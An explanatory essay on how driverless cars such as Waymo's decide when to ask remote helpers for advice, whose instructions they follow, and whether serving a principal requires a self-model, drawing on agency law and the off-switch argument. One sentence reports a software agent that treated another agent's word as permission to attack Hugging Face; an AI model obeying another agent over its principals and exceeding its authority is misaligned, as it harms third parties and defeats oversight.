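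Whether a car should ask for help also depends on how long it will wait. Suppose the car gains 1 point if it crosses a dark junction safely and loses 5 if the crossing goes badly, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening. Crossing without help then gains 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4 points on average. With a reliable helper, the car would cross only when it was safe and gain 0.9 on average, so asking adds half a point. If the car loses 0.02 points for each minute it blocks the junction, asking is worthwhile for waits of up to 25 minutes. If the chance of a bad crossing is only 1 per cent, asking adds just 0.05 points, and the car shouldn't wait longer than two and a half minutes. A car that overestimates its chance of failure will therefore block a junction for too long, while one that underestimates it will cross when it should have asked. When the wait is long and the crossing is dangerous, the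 best choice may be to pull over somewhere harmless.

A car without general judgement can still handle an unforeseen situation if a remote helper supplies the judgement. But Waymo's helpers don't watch the cars for signs of trouble, and a car that doesn't recognise a construction zone won't request help with it. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 situations that its software can't handle, recognises 950 of them, and gets correct advice on 98 per cent of those. It acts on wrong advice in 19 situations and never requests help in the 50 it didn't recognise. Better helpers could reduce only the 19 errors caused by wrong advice.

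### For whom a driverless car decides

A driverless taxi takes instructions from several parties at once. The passenger chooses the destination, the company decides where and when the car may run, a police officer can override the traffic lights, and the law limits all of them. On most journeys their instructions are compatible, so it doesn't matter which take priority.

Sam Cooper, Waymo's program manager for incident response, told the city's supervisors that the company didn't pause its service at once during the blackout because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations, as The Voice of San Francisco reports. That policy put passengers ahead of the ambulances and fire engines that needed the streets. In another case, Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that vandals attacked a Waymo with a passenger inside, who was helpless and in danger.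 A human driver might have forced a way out. A car that never moves towards people can't do that, but letting passengers override the rule would also let them drive at innocent pedestrians.

The car did not weigh one person's interests against another's in either case. The company had mostly decided the matter beforehand, when it wrote its protocols and set limits on what the car would do. Waymo's refusal to suspend its service while Austin's school buses were loading was also a company decision. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating once there is proof that its cars break traffic laws. An individual car could not make that decision, because it concerns the whole fleet.

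Koopman told Gazetteer SF in 2024 (*Take me Waymo, I’m home*) that a human driver is "the captain of the ship", responsible for anything that happens to it as well as for steering. He asked who fills that role when a computer can only navigate traffic. The law has a partial answer. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a program can't legally be an agent. A 2017 Texas law made the owner of a driving system the vehicle's operator for the purpose of traffic rules. These rules help determine who is responsible after a violation, but not what the car should do when its passenger and the fire brigade want different things.

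### Whether serving a principal requires a self-model

On one view, a system can't properly serve its principal, the party whose authority it uses, unless it represents both the principal's aims and the limits of its own authority. The law of agency supports this view for human agents. Under the *Restatement*, an agent's authority includes what is necessary to achieve the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Instructions alone are rarely enough, because nobody can foresee every circumstance. Suppose a pregnant woman asks a self-driving car to take her to a hospital's main entrance, and the entrance is closed. A car that has only the address may stop there, whereas a taxi driver would understand that she wants a doctor and look for another way in.

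Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield developed this point in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compared an AI system's instructions to an employment contract, which always has gaps, and argued that people fill these gaps with shared norms that machines lack. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which Hadfield-Menell wrote with three colleagues, gives a reason for a machine to represent its uncertainty about what its principal wants. As at the dark junction, a machine that isn't sure whether its principal would approve of an action expects to do better by letting her stop it, provided she judges well, but it gains nothing from her veto if it is certain what she wants.

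The opposing view is that a tool with fixed limits can serve someone without representing her. A lift carries people to the floors they choose and stays within its shaft. A driverless car could accept only destinations within its operating domain, offer the woman a button for the emergency entrance, and ask a helper about anything else. A fixed rule that the stop button always works also achieves the practical aim of the off-switch argument. It may be more dependable, because a machine that has to work out why it should stop may get the answer wrong. The incentive to defer also weakens when the human often makes mistakes, as the helper in Austin did, whereas a fixed rule applies regardless.

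The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority also gives some support to the tool view. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that a legitimate order replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons behind it. A driver can obey an officer's signal without knowing why the road is closed, and so can a self-driving car. But both have to recognise who may give the order and what it covers.

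Recognising authority is fairly easy when messages arrive electronically. Waymo's helpers log in with security hardware, and each can use only the tools the company has certified them for. A car can check a login without understanding authority, but the checks have to cover every source of instructions. The software agent that took another agent's word as permission to attack Hugging Face had no such protection. A person standing in the road has no login, so the car has to judge from clothes, gestures and surroundings whether she is an officer, a construction worker or somebody playing a joke. A designer can write rules for this too, but the car will sometimes obey people who have no authority and ignore people who do.

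A vehicle whose permissions can change during a journey also needs more than a fixed limit. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a recent California law lets emergency services tell driverless cars to stay out of an area. To comply, a car must record which streets it may no longer enter and use that record when choosing a route. The record is a small model of the car's own authority, but it doesn't need to include why the streets are closed or what the fire brigade wants.

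A representation of the principal's aims becomes more useful when the stored permissions don't cover a case and nobody can answer in time. California law requires companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to KQED, but the rule doesn't cover requests from the cars themselves. A company can leave the judgement to humans if it has enough of them available or can safely park the waiting cars. Parking would have protected the ambulances in San Francisco, but not the passenger whom the vandals had trapped.
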